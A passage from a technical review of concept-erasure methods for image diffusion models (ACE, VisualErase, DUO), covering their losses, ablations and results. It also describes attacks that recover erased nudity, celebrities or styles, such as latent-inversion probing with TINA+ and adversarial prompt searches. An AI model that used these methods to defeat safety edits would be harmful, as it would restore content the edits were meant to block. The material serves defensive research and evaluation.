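The optimiser changes only a LoRA, a set of small matrices added to the frozen weights. For characters, training takes 1,500 steps, with the retention loss weighted at 0.8, the ESD loss at 0.01 and the third loss at 0.19.

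The table gives the multiple of $g$, derived algebraically from these targets, that the guided prediction would contain if the ESD and unconditional losses fell to zero and no other prompt were affected. A positive number means a push towards the concept. The calculation leaves out the correction.

| Prompt and scale | Original | ESD | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name, $w = 7.5$ | +7.5 | −22.5 | −42 |
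| Concept's name, $w = 1$ | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| Unrelated prompt, $w = 7.5$ | 0 | 0 | −19.5 |
| Unrelated prompt, $w = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty prompt, any $w$ | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Real training stops well short of these values, but their signs should hold. The third row shows the protection against editing that ACE adds, and the last row shows the drawback of that protection.

### Editing pictures of erased characters

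Wang and colleagues erased ten cartoon characters, one per model. For each character, they generated 15 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, and used the erased models to edit each picture with 11 short texts such as "sunglasses" or "red clothes". They edited with LEDITS++ at an editing scale of 10. This tool inverts the picture and then applies guidance within a region set by attention masks. Because of the masks, the table above is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

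Another test used MasaCtrl, which changes a character's pose while reusing keys and values from the source picture's self-attention. The prompts name the character, as in "Full body shot of Mickey Mouse running", so the test does not separate the effect of the unconditional term from any effect of the ESD loss.

The baselines included SPM, which erases with a lightweight adapter, and MACE, which merges several LoRA edits in closed form. The scores below measure how closely the picture matches the character's name, according to CLIP. They should be low for the erased character and high for the other nine.

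| Method | LEDITS++, erased | LEDITS++, others | MasaCtrl, erased | MasaCtrl, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| ESD | 0.306 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.307 |
| SPM | 0.302 | 0.303 | 0.293 | 0.311 |
| MACE | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.297 | 0.312 |
| RECE | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.238 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.310 | 0.311 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| ACE | 0.274 | 0.303 | 0.196 | 0.311 |

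With unrelated instructions, only ACE clearly separates the erased character from the rest. AdvUnlearn scores high because it barely changed the pictures. Its LPIPS, a measure of visible difference from the source picture, was about 0.01 for every character, compared with 0.063 for the original model. The other baselines' scores may also be largely due to reconstruction from the inverted latent.

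ACE has a moderate effect on edits, lowering the average CLIP score from the original model's 0.308 to 0.274. When prompts asked for the erased character directly, ACE's images scored 0.175, which is roughly the score when the character is gone. The drop to 0.274 is about a quarter of the drop to 0.175. Perhaps a quarter of the edited images lost the character completely, or perhaps most of them lost some of the likeness. An average CLIP score cannot distinguish these cases, and Wang and colleagues give no success rate for edits.

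For nudity, they transferred the erasure to a separate inpainting model and edited 200 pictures of men and women with 20 texts, some explicit and some adversarial. A nudity detector counted exposed body parts per 100 pictures. The count was 30 before editing. After editing, it was 81 with the ordinary model, 56 with SPM, 40 with ACE and 38 with AdvUnlearn. Most of these texts suggest nudity or revealing clothes, so here too the conditional loss probably accounts for part of the reduction.

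Editing has since been used to test other kinds of method. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which needs no training and works on the newer flow-matching generators, includes example edits that remove concepts already in the source picture.

### Which loss does the work

An ablation added ACE's losses one at a time. The figures are CLIP scores for the ten characters again, with LEDITS++ for the edits.

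| Losses | Edited, erased | Edited, others | Generated, erased | Generated, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD loss only | 0.301 | 0.305 | 0.171 | 0.246 |
| With unconditional loss | 0.285 | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.283 |
| With prior constraint | 0.274 | 0.300 | 0.159 | 0.254 |
| With correction (full ACE) | 0.274 | 0.303 | 0.175 | 0.295 |

The unconditional loss accounts for 0.016 of the 0.027 drop on edited pictures of the erased character. The prior constraint accounts for the rest, even though it contains no erasure target. This fits the leakage formula, because the constraint keeps predictions for other prompts fixed, which lets the unconditional shift have its full effect.

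Although it is a retention loss, the prior constraint also made generated images of other characters worse, lowering their score from 0.283 to 0.254. The algebra suggests that if the response to "Donald Duck" is fixed and the unconditional prediction has moved towards Mickey Mouse, guidance pushes pictures of Donald away from the features he shares with Mickey. The correction removes these shared features from the unconditional target, which raised the score to 0.295 without weakening protection against editing.

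Generated images of other characters therefore score almost as high as the original model's 0.301, but this comparison favours ACE because its training explicitly protected the concepts tested. All ten test characters are on its list of 30 related concepts, as are all ten painters in a similar test of artistic styles. LPIPS also shows more change than CLIP does. By that measure, pictures of other characters differed from the original model's by 0.196 with ACE, 0.107 with SPM and 0.134 with MACE.

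Captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset provide a more independent check. On 1,000 captions, erasing a character moved FID from 62.00 to 62.13 and the CLIP score from 0.3119 to 0.3112, both smaller changes than ESD's. Erasing nudity worsened both scores more. On 30,000 captions, FID rose from 14.07 to 14.69 and the CLIP score fell from 0.313 to 0.308. AdvUnlearn, the only baseline with comparable nudity removal, had an FID of 15.35 and a CLIP score of 0.293.

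### When the prompt is empty

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the unconditional prediction towards the concept makes the concept more likely to appear in images made from that prediction. Their proposed correction weakens this pull but doesn't reverse it. The correction is especially weak for nudity, where $\eta_u = 3$, $\eta_p = 1$ and $\gamma_p = 1$, and the related concepts are people in coats, jeans and winter clothes. The unconditional target therefore contains $3g - g_p$, which pushes towards nudity and away from clothed people. Guidance reverses both directions, but they remain when the prompt is empty.

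Neither the paper nor its supplement tests sampling with an empty prompt or at $w = 1$. The tests against adversarial prompts do not cover these cases, because all three attacks work through the text. On 142 nudity prompts, the attacks succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average against ACE, 62.1 percent against ESD and 16.5 percent against AdvUnlearn. This is a strong result for ACE, which uses no adversarial training.

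An easy first check would be to generate a few hundred images from random noise with an empty prompt, before and after the edit. ACE trains on some very noisy latents, which look much like ordinary starting noise, so the concept could appear even without a search for a special latent. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. *VisualErase*, a later paper by Xiang and colleagues, applies this test to its baselines, which do not include ACE.

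The unconditional loss is a form of avoidance, in Lu and colleagues' terms. It depends on guidance and on the sampler using the edited model for both predictions. Without guidance, it is meant to make the concept more likely. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues recommend taking the unconditional prediction from the base model to improve image quality, which would set $\Delta_u$ to zero and leave only the effects on prompted predictions.

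Reversing the sign of ACE's target would not solve the problem. If the unconditional prediction moved away from the concept while prompted predictions stayed fixed, guided images would move towards it, 6.5 times as far at the usual guidance scale of $w = 7.5$. To suppress the concept in both unconditional and guided predictions, the predictions for the concept's name and any other prompt an editor might use must also move away, by more than $1 - 1/w$ of the same distance, or 87 percent at $w = 7.5$. *VisualErase* trains both the unconditional and prompted predictions towards a single target without the concept. This matters because if both change by the same $\Delta$, the guided prediction also changes by $\Delta$ at every scale.

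## Redirecting images of the concept to edited copies without it

ESD and ACE compute their targets from the original model's response to the concept's name. VisualErase, which Xiang and colleagues released in October 2026, takes its target from a pair of pictures, one showing the concept and the other an edited copy that keeps everything else. It trains the denoiser to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second, with and without a prompt.

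Earlier erasure methods had used image pairs, including DUO, a preference-training method. *SafeGen* (2024) had also trained on images with an empty prompt. It paired nude pictures with copies that had a mosaic over the nudity, and trained only the self-attention layers to turn the first into the second. It needed only 100 sets of pictures, each with an unrelated harmless photo to protect other content. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) made more natural pairs by using an image editor to put clothes on the subject. But it trained only the model's response to the concept's prompt, and its target came from the frozen model's predictions, with the pictures supplied as image prompts. VisualErase uses natural counterparts, trains with and without the prompt, and computes its target from the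 two images' latents alone.

### Making the counterparts

The denoiser learns every difference between an image and its edited copy, including accidental ones such as a changed pose. Xiang and colleagues therefore used editing tools that leave the rest of the scene unchanged, with a different procedure for each kind of concept.

For Van Gogh's style, they made ten realistic versions of each of 100 source pictures, which gave 1,000 pairs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 redrew the whole picture, and a ControlNet, an added network conditioned on maps of the source's outlines and depth, kept the new version close to both.

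For Taylor Swift's identity, a celebrity detector located her face in each of 50 pictures. The same editor then replaced it with an invented person's face, keeping the pose, expression and lighting. It produced six versions of each picture, and Swift was not among the detector's top 20 predictions for any of the 300. Xiang and colleagues kept the most natural version of each picture.

For nudity, they made 109 pairs. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, marked the regions to cover, and an inpainting model filled them with opaque clothing that suited the scene.

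The face and clothing edits are local. If $\tilde x$ is the edited candidate and $\Omega$ a mask that is 1 inside the edited region and 0 outside, the counterpart is

$$x^{\text{ref}} = \Omega \odot \tilde x + (1-\Omega)\odot x^{\text{src}}$$

Pixels outside the mask are therefore identical in both pictures, and intermediate mask values soften the edge. The style edit has no mask, and it removes more than Van Gogh's style because a realistic counterpart no longer looks like a painting. The denoiser can't learn from the pairs which of these changes was intended.

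Xiang and colleagues also tried a commercial GPT-based image service, which refused to edit a picture of Swift. When they gave it only a description of the scene, it produced attractive pictures, but the poses, objects and viewpoints were different, so they would not work as counterparts.

### The target

The autoencoder turns the two pictures into latents $z^{\text{src}}$ and $z^{\text{ref}}$. As in ordinary diffusion training, random noise $\epsilon$ then spoils the source latent:

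$$z_t^{\text{src}} = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The ordinary training target is $\epsilon$, and a model that predicts it recovers the source picture. VisualErase needs the noise prediction that would lead to the counterpart instead. Setting the clean estimate $(z_t^{\text{src}} - \sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$ equal to $z^{\text{ref}}$ and solving for $\hat\epsilon$ gives

$$\epsilon_t^{\text{redir}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\left(z_t^{\text{src}} - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

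Substituting the formula for $z_t^{\text{src}}$ shows what this target contains:

$$\epsilon_t^{\text{redir}} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}})$$

The training target is the ordinary denoising target plus a correction proportional to the difference between the latents of the original image and its edited copy. Where the latents agree, the correction is zero and the model trains on ordinary denoising.

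Suppose, for example, that the latents and noise are single numbers, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$, $z^{\text{src}} = 1.0$, $z^{\text{ref}} = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The noisy latent is $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. The target is $(1.1 - 0.8 \times 0.2)/0.6$, or about 1.567, which is the original noise of 0.5 plus a correction of about 1.067. If the model predicts 1.567, its clean estimate is $(1.1 - 0.6 \times 1.567)/0.8 = 0.2$, the counterpart, whereas predicting 0.5 would give 1.0, the source.

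With the same two latents, the correction depends strongly on the amount of noise:

| $\alpha_t$ | $\sigma_t$ | Correction | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 5.61 | 31.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.08 | 0.006 |

Even the smallest correction to the noise prediction moves the clean estimate from 1.0 to 0.2, because computing that estimate multiplies the noise prediction by $\sigma_t/\alpha_t$. But the last column shows that a model that ignores the correction has only a tiny error at high noise. The loss therefore gives much more weight to steps where the picture is already fairly clear than to the early steps that set the layout.

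The denoiser receives only the noisy latent, which is not enough to identify exactly which pair it came from. Squared error is lowest when the denoiser predicts the average of all the counterparts that fit the latent, and averages of varied pictures tend to be blurry. This may be why the nudity model sometimes generates clothes and sometimes a blurry patch that resembles censorship, although Xiang and colleagues do not test that explanation.

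### Training both predictions

The redirection loss applies the same target to the conditional and the unconditional prediction, on the same noisy latent:

$$L_{\text{redir}} = \lambda_c\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{src}},t,c) - \epsilon_t^{\text{redir}}\|^2 + \lambda_u\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{src}},t,\varnothing) - \epsilon_t^{\text{redir}}\|^2$$

Here $c$ is the source picture's prompt. If both predictions reach the target, so does the guided prediction, at any guidance scale.

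The retention loss reuses the counterparts as examples of content to protect. It adds noise to the counterpart latent and holds the edited model to the frozen original's prediction:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{\text{ref}},t,c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t^{\text{ref}},t,c_r)\|^2$$

In each training step, $c_r$ is either the source prompt or the empty prompt, with equal probability. Xiang and colleagues set $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ to 0.5 and gave the retention loss a weight of 1.

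These two losses conflict at high noise. The noisy source and the noisy counterpart differ by $\alpha_t(z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{ref}})$, which is only 0.08 in the last row of the table. One loss trains the denoiser to change its prediction, while the other trains it to keep the original prediction for almost the same input. Their average weights are equal for each prompt, so the best compromise is roughly halfway between the two predictions. If the source prompt names Van Gogh, the original prediction leans towards his style, so the earliest steps may keep some of the concept, which later steps would have to remove.

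### Results against seven attacks

Xiang and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase one concept per model. For Van Gogh and Swift, they trained all the projections in the attention layers (93.5 million weights) for 1,000 steps in batches of four pairs. They then tried to recover each concept with seven existing attacks. Five of these search for prompts, and a sixth, CCE, fits an embedding.

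The seventh, the text-free probe TINA+, takes a picture of the concept and uses the erased model, with an empty prompt, to work back to a starting latent. It uses optimisation to correct the errors of ordinary DDIM inversion and penalises latents whose overall magnitude is too low for real diffusion. The erased model then generates a picture from that latent, again with an empty prompt.

The table gives success rates in percent, and one column shows the best of the six text attacks. FID and CLIP come from 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, and the CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

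| Concept and model | FID | CLIP | Plain prompt | Best text attack | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Van Gogh:** original | 14.0 | 26.6 | 76.0 | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| ESD | 14.5 | 25.9 | 2.0 | 32.0 | 60.0 |
| STEREO | 15.8 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| VisualErase | 14.7 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Taylor Swift:** original | 14.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ESD | 13.0 | 26.5 | 38.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
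| STEREO | 18.3 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| VisualErase | 13.8 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| **Nudity:** original | 14.0 | 26.6 | 35.6 | 70.5 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 13.6 | 25.6 | 2.5 | 46.5 | 39.0 |
| STEREO | 15.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 15.5 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

STEREO, which trains against inputs that bring back the erased concept, stops nearly all the text attacks but does little against TINA+. VisualErase stops both and has a better FID and CLIP score than STEREO for all three concepts.

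The test sets are small. TINA+ used 50 pictures each for Van Gogh and Swift and 118 for nudity. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent after zero successes in 50 attempts, and 2.5 percent after zero in 118. The gaps between STEREO and VisualErase are much larger than these margins. Text attacks on Swift produced eight apparent successes across three methods, and Xiang and colleagues publish all eight pictures to argue that the detector was wrong. They do not discuss the three pictures counted as successes in the 6 percent rate for TINA+.

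The quality scores are based on everyday captions, which rarely describe a painting in another artist's style or a portrait of another singer. Erasure is most likely to damage these kinds of images, but the paper doesn't test either. This is a serious omission for Van Gogh, because the realistic counterparts could teach the model to avoid painted styles in general.

Training to erase Van Gogh took 14.2 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 30.0 minutes for STEREO. Neither figure includes preparing the pictures, which took another 11.8 minutes for STEREO. Xiang and colleagues do not report how long the VisualErase pairs took to make.

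### Which losses and which weights matter

An ablation on Van Gogh's style trained the same attention layers with different losses:

| Losses | TINA+ | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional only | 66.0 | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| Unconditional only | 2.0 | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Both | 0.0 | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, with retention | 0.0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |

With the conditional loss alone, recovery stays at 66 percent, slightly worse than ESD's 60 percent. Better targets therefore do not prevent recovery if training always uses a prompt. Kim and colleagues' method may have the same weakness, because it also trains only the prompted prediction.

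The unconditional loss accounts for nearly all of the drop in TINA+ success, and the difference between 2 and 0 percent is a single image. Used alone, it also damages other images the most, as expected, because the unconditional prediction is used to generate every guided image. Adding the conditional loss lowers FID from 25.3 to 22.0, perhaps because the two predictions then shift together. Adding retention lowers it to 14.7 without raising TINA+ success. The ablation includes no text attacks, so it doesn't test whether the unconditional loss alone would stop them.

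A second ablation kept all the losses and changed which weights they could train. UDA is one of the attacks that search for prompts.

| Trained weights | Millions | UDA | TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 | 2.0 | 46.0 | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 17.4 |
| All self-attention | 49.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 14.2 |
| All attention | 93.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
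| Everything except cross-attention | 815.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 |

The first row has the fewest trainable weights, the highest recovery and the worst FID. The attention formula suggests that this is because the keys and values are the same for every picture when the prompt is empty, so editing their weights can only replace one fixed set with another. The queries carry the information about what is in the picture, but this edit leaves the query weights unchanged. That makes it hard to target Van Gogh, and the edit disturbs everything else as well.

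Below the first row, recovery differs by one to three pictures out of 50. These differences are too small to show that training all attention is safer than training self-attention alone, which has a slightly better FID.

An independent audit gives some support for editing weights outside cross-attention. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six other erasure methods by adding directions computed from the original model to the erased model's internal activations. Fire hydrants returned in 69 percent of images with ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention, and in 18 percent with ESD-u, which trains the rest of the U-Net. For cats, the rates were 74 and 10 percent. There were exceptions, such as bicycles, which returned every time with both methods.

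For nudity, training all attention layers still left TINA+ with a 6.8 percent success rate. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of poses and compositions. They ranked the weights outside cross-attention by the average size of the redirection loss's gradient, then trained only the top 10 percent, 81.5 million weights, for 5,000 steps. Recovery fell to zero with an FID of 15.5, compared with 0.8 percent and an FID of 16.7 when they trained every weight outside cross-attention. They compared these options on the same test cases used for the final results, so the best option's score is probably slightly better than it would be on new cases.

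### A different judge for nudity

Earlier work on nudity, including the TINA+ paper by Xiang and colleagues, mostly counted a success whenever NudeNet found exposed body parts. The VisualErase paper uses a stricter rule, which counts a picture only if breasts, genitals, the anus or bare buttocks are recognisable. Bare male chests, underwear and heavy blur do not count. The rule combines NudeNet's confidence with the answers to two questions about each picture from LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge image safety.

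The choice changes the results considerably. These are success rates on the same pictures under each judge:

| Model | UDA, NudeNet | UDA, new rule | TINA+, NudeNet | TINA+, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 39.8 | 100.0 | 42.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2 | 0.7 | 92.4 | 44.9 |
| STEREO | 25.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 30.5 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

VisualErase has a large lead on TINA+ under both judges. Its perfect score depends on the new rule, and under NudeNet it does slightly worse than STEREO and AdvUnlearn against UDA.

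There is good reason to distrust NudeNet here, because the pictures it flagged after VisualErase include armour, puppets and covered people. *TEA* (2026), from another group, reports a similar problem with the newer generator FLUX.1-dev. On one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9 percent of the unerased model's images, while LlavaGuard flagged 11.5 percent. The paper's examples of images that NudeNet still flagged after erasure show clothed people.

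The new rule has weaknesses too. Xiang and colleagues chose its thresholds on 83 labelled pictures, where it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 true cases. It may make more errors on new pictures, since these error rates come from the same pictures used to set the thresholds. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes after a similar comparison that a difference in rankings does not by itself show which judge is right. A blind review of the disputed pictures by people outside the project would help settle that question.

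### How much weight TINA+ can bear

VisualErase shares five of its six authors with the TINA+ paper, so the team knew the probe well when they designed the defence. No outside group has yet reported testing the defence.

The probe includes a control for pictures carried in the latent. When Xiang and colleagues ran ordinary DDIM inversion on a randomly initialised network, the detectors still recognised Van Gogh in 48 percent of the outputs and Swift in 86 percent. With TINA+, both rates fell to zero. This rules out recovery by a network that cannot denoise, but it doesn't test a competent model that was never trained on the concept. Such a model might also reproduce the picture, in which case STEREO's high scores would overstate how much of the concept it retains. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the directions they add in their own audit may themselves supply the missing concept.

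VisualErase's result of zero shows that a working denoiser can defeat the probe. But VisualErase was trained to turn Van Gogh's pictures into something else rather than to forget them. That suits an image editor that must not output the concept.

The defence also trains on nearly the same inputs that the probe uses. TINA+ begins by adding noise to the latent of a concept picture and processing it with an empty prompt. The unconditional loss does the same during training. Xiang and colleagues do not say whether the training pictures and the probe's pictures (50 of each for Swift) are separate. If they overlap, part of the result could come from memorising the training pictures. A test on real photographs from an unrelated source would be more convincing.

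The range of concepts is also narrow. The TINA+ paper attacked STEREO on three celebrities and succeeded with 94 percent of pictures of Swift, 64 percent of Adam Lambert and 46 percent of Elon Musk. VisualErase reports only Swift, the case where STEREO did worst. For objects, it shows only example pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish. Xiang and colleagues give no success rate because the classifier often labels other fish and fishing scenes as tench, although the TINA+ paper reports rates for tench using the same kind of classifier. All the measured results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net model from 2022, with only one concept erased from each edited model.

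The paper and its appendices don't test completion of a half-finished image, a task in which Lu and colleagues found that STEREO could still produce the erased concept. That test would be especially useful here because the erased model takes over while the latent is still very noisy and the redirection loss is weak. The paper also doesn't test whether brief fine-tuning revives the concept. All seven attacks it uses predate VisualErase, so none is adapted to its training.

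There is also no test with image prompts. An image-prompt adapter would give the denoiser a condition that neither redirection loss covers, since both use only the source text or an empty prompt. The edited self-attention layers might still redirect the image once it begins to resemble the concept. In the nudity model, any such protection would have to come from outside the cross-attention layers, which training leaves unchanged.

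## Preference training on pairs of images with and without the concept

VisualErase trains the denoiser towards one particular picture. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) introduced an older method, DUO, in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. DUO also uses image pairs, but its loss only ranks the two pictures, so that the one without the concept becomes more likely than the one with it. They argued that nudity has too many synonyms and indirect descriptions to erase them all by name, so they trained on unsafe images instead.

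### Why the images come in pairs

The simplest way to train on unsafe images is gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at denoising them. But a photograph of a naked woman in a forest also has a woman, a forest and a photographic style, and gradient ascent makes the model less likely to generate those too. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' tests, where gradient ascent damaged other concepts.

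To target nudity rather than the woman or the forest, preference training can pair a picture of a naked woman in a forest with a picture of the same scene in which she is clothed. Training makes the first picture less likely and the second more likely, so the effects on the woman and the forest largely cancel, leaving mainly the effect on nudity.

Swapping "naked" for "dressed" in the prompt often changed the rest of the scene too. Park and colleagues therefore made the second picture with SDEdit, the editing method from Meng and colleagues:

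1. The original model generates an unsafe picture from the prompt "naked".
2. SDEdit adds noise up to 75 percent of the full range, which leaves only the coarse features.
3. The model denoises the result with the prompt "dressed". "Naked" serves as a negative prompt, meaning that guidance pushes away from it.
4. NudeNet checks both pictures, and the process repeats if the first shows no nudity or the second still does.

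This produced 256 pairs, although a later test showed little benefit from using more than 64. With so much noise, the images in each pair match less closely than in VisualErase's masked edits, so the model can learn more accidental differences along with the intended one.

Because violence was harder to define, Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror. They made 64 image pairs for each category, trained a separate LoRA on each set and merged the four LoRAs.

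### From a preference to a loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from work on language models by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from a reward $r(x)$, an unknown score for how desirable an output $x$ is. The probability of preferring $x^+$ to $x^-$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x^+ \succ x^-) = S\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-)\big), \qquad S(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

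Suppose we want a model with a high average reward that stays close to the original. We can subtract a penalty from the reward: $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities depart from the original's. The best model under this objective has probabilities proportional to $p_{\theta^*}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(x)} + \text{constant}$$

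The constant cancels when we subtract one reward from another, so we can put this expression into the preference formula and train the model directly on pairs, without estimating a reward.

A diffusion model has no easily computed $p_\theta(x)$, so Wallace and colleagues' diffusion version of DPO uses denoising error in its place. A picture on which the model makes smaller errors counts as likelier. Let $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the latents of the safe and unsafe pictures. For either one, noised to $z_t$ with noise $\epsilon$, the change in error since training began is

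$$d(z) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\|^2$$

As before, $\theta^*$ denotes the frozen original weights. The loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log S\big(-\beta\,[d(z^+) - d(z^-)]\big)$$

The DUO paper prints one sign inside the brackets differently, but its derivation leads to this version. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also includes a factor for the number of timesteps and a weight for the noise level, which we can treat as constants and absorb into $\beta$.

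The table uses invented errors to illustrate how the loss responds when $\beta = 500$. The last column gives the weight $S(\beta[d(z^+)-d(z^-)])$, which scales the training update.

| Edited model | $d(z^+)$ | $d(z^-)$ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Favours the safe picture | −0.002 | +0.002 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Favours the unsafe picture | +0.002 | −0.002 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
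| Worse at both | +0.010 | +0.014 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

When the model ranks a pair wrongly, the loss is high and the update is large, but the update shrinks once the ranking is clearly right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

$\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the gap between the two changes in error grows. The weight reaches 0.12 when the gap is $2/\beta$, which is 0.02 at $\beta=100$ and 0.001 at $\beta=2{,}000$. With a larger $\beta$, training therefore stops closer to the original model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 0.5 whatever the gap, and in Park and colleagues' tests both image quality and unrelated content suffered.

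The last row of the table shows how a preference differs from the fixed target in VisualErase. The edited model has become worse at denoising both pictures, yet its loss is as low as in the second row because the loss depends only on the difference in error between the two pictures. A preference specifies which picture should be likelier, but not what the model should produce instead. Regression to a counterpart would penalise the larger error on the safe picture. It also has an endpoint, whereas the preference loss can always fall further if the error on the unsafe picture grows.

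### Preserving the first step

Park and colleagues found that the built-in penalty for leaving the original model did not protect other content well enough. They added a retention loss that applies only to pure noise:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_T) - \epsilon_\theta(z_T)\|^2$$

At $t=T$ the latent contains almost no trace of a picture, so this term shouldn't protect the unsafe features that the other loss is meant to remove. When $\beta$ was small, models trained without the term produced unrecognisable images from everyday captions, while models trained with it produced plausible ones.

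This term also affects recovery through the latent. The edited model makes nearly the same first prediction as the original from any starting noise, including noise that leads to nudity, so the erasing has to happen in later steps.

DUO trains a LoRA on all of the U-Net except its cross-attention layers, to make the edit depend less on the prompt. The paper's formulas omit the prompt, and its implementation details don't specify which one was used in training. The prompt matters because training only the prompted prediction gave little protection against TINA+ in VisualErase's ablation.

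### DUO's results

Park and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DUO and tested it against four attacks. Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt supply adversarial prompts without using the model's weights, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses the weights to search for prompts. Concept Inversion, the only one that starts from images, fits an embedding to unsafe pictures, but the erased model still receives that embedding as text input. None of the attacks used an image prompt, a partly noised picture or an inverted latent. Xiang and colleagues did not include DUO among the twelve methods they tested with TINA+, and it is not one of the baselines in the VisualErase paper.

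Within those limits, DUO blocked nearly 90 percent of attempts to recover nudity after it was erased, at $\beta=500$ for attacks without access to the weights and $\beta=250$ for attacks with access. On 30,000 everyday captions, FID rose only from 13.52 to 13.59 at $\beta=250$, compared with 14.07 for ESD, and the CLIP score fell from 30.95 to 30.84. The trade-off was steeper for violence, with an FID of 13.37 at $\beta=1{,}000$ but 18.28 at $\beta=500$. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net.

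For *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) retrained DUO from its published code. They tested it on nudity with 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts and on violence with 150 prompts from I2P, a standard set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Similarity in this table is 1 minus the LPIPS distance from the original model's images.

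| $\beta$ | Nudity blocked (%) | Similarity | Violence blocked (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7 | 0.54 | 60.7 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 92.6 | 0.70 | 75.3 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 71.6 | 0.77 | 61.3 | 0.82 |
| 2,000 | 44.2 | 0.80 | 18.7 | 0.92 |

These results support the original figures for nudity. They also show that a stronger edit is not always safer, because at $\beta = 250$ the model changed far more than at $\beta = 500$ but blocked less violence. Perhaps the classifier also classified the degraded pictures as disturbing.

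Shin and colleagues then fitted an embedding to unsafe pictures on each DUO model and used it as a negative prompt. For nudity at $\beta=2{,}000$, this raised the share blocked from 44 to 94 percent with one guidance method, while ordinary negative prompts such as "Nudity" raised it only to 48 percent. Guidance can steer away from a concept only if the model still represents it in some form, so at this weak setting DUO seems to have weakened the model's response to the usual words more than it removed the concept itself. At $\beta=500$, the embedding raised the share from 93 to 98 percent, but the images also differed more from the originals.

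Under the Concept Inversion attack, the model with $\beta=250$ produced completely corrupted images rather than images of clothed people. Park and colleagues report that they could hardly block this attack without pushing the output far from realistic images. The preference loss allows this because it rewards a larger error on unsafe images without specifying what should replace them.

### Preference training in few-step models

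DUO was designed for samplers that take around 50 steps. Many deployed generators are distilled versions, which have been trained further to turn noise into a finished image in only two to eight steps. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the usual preference losses work less well on these models, and proposed Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning (CePU) instead.

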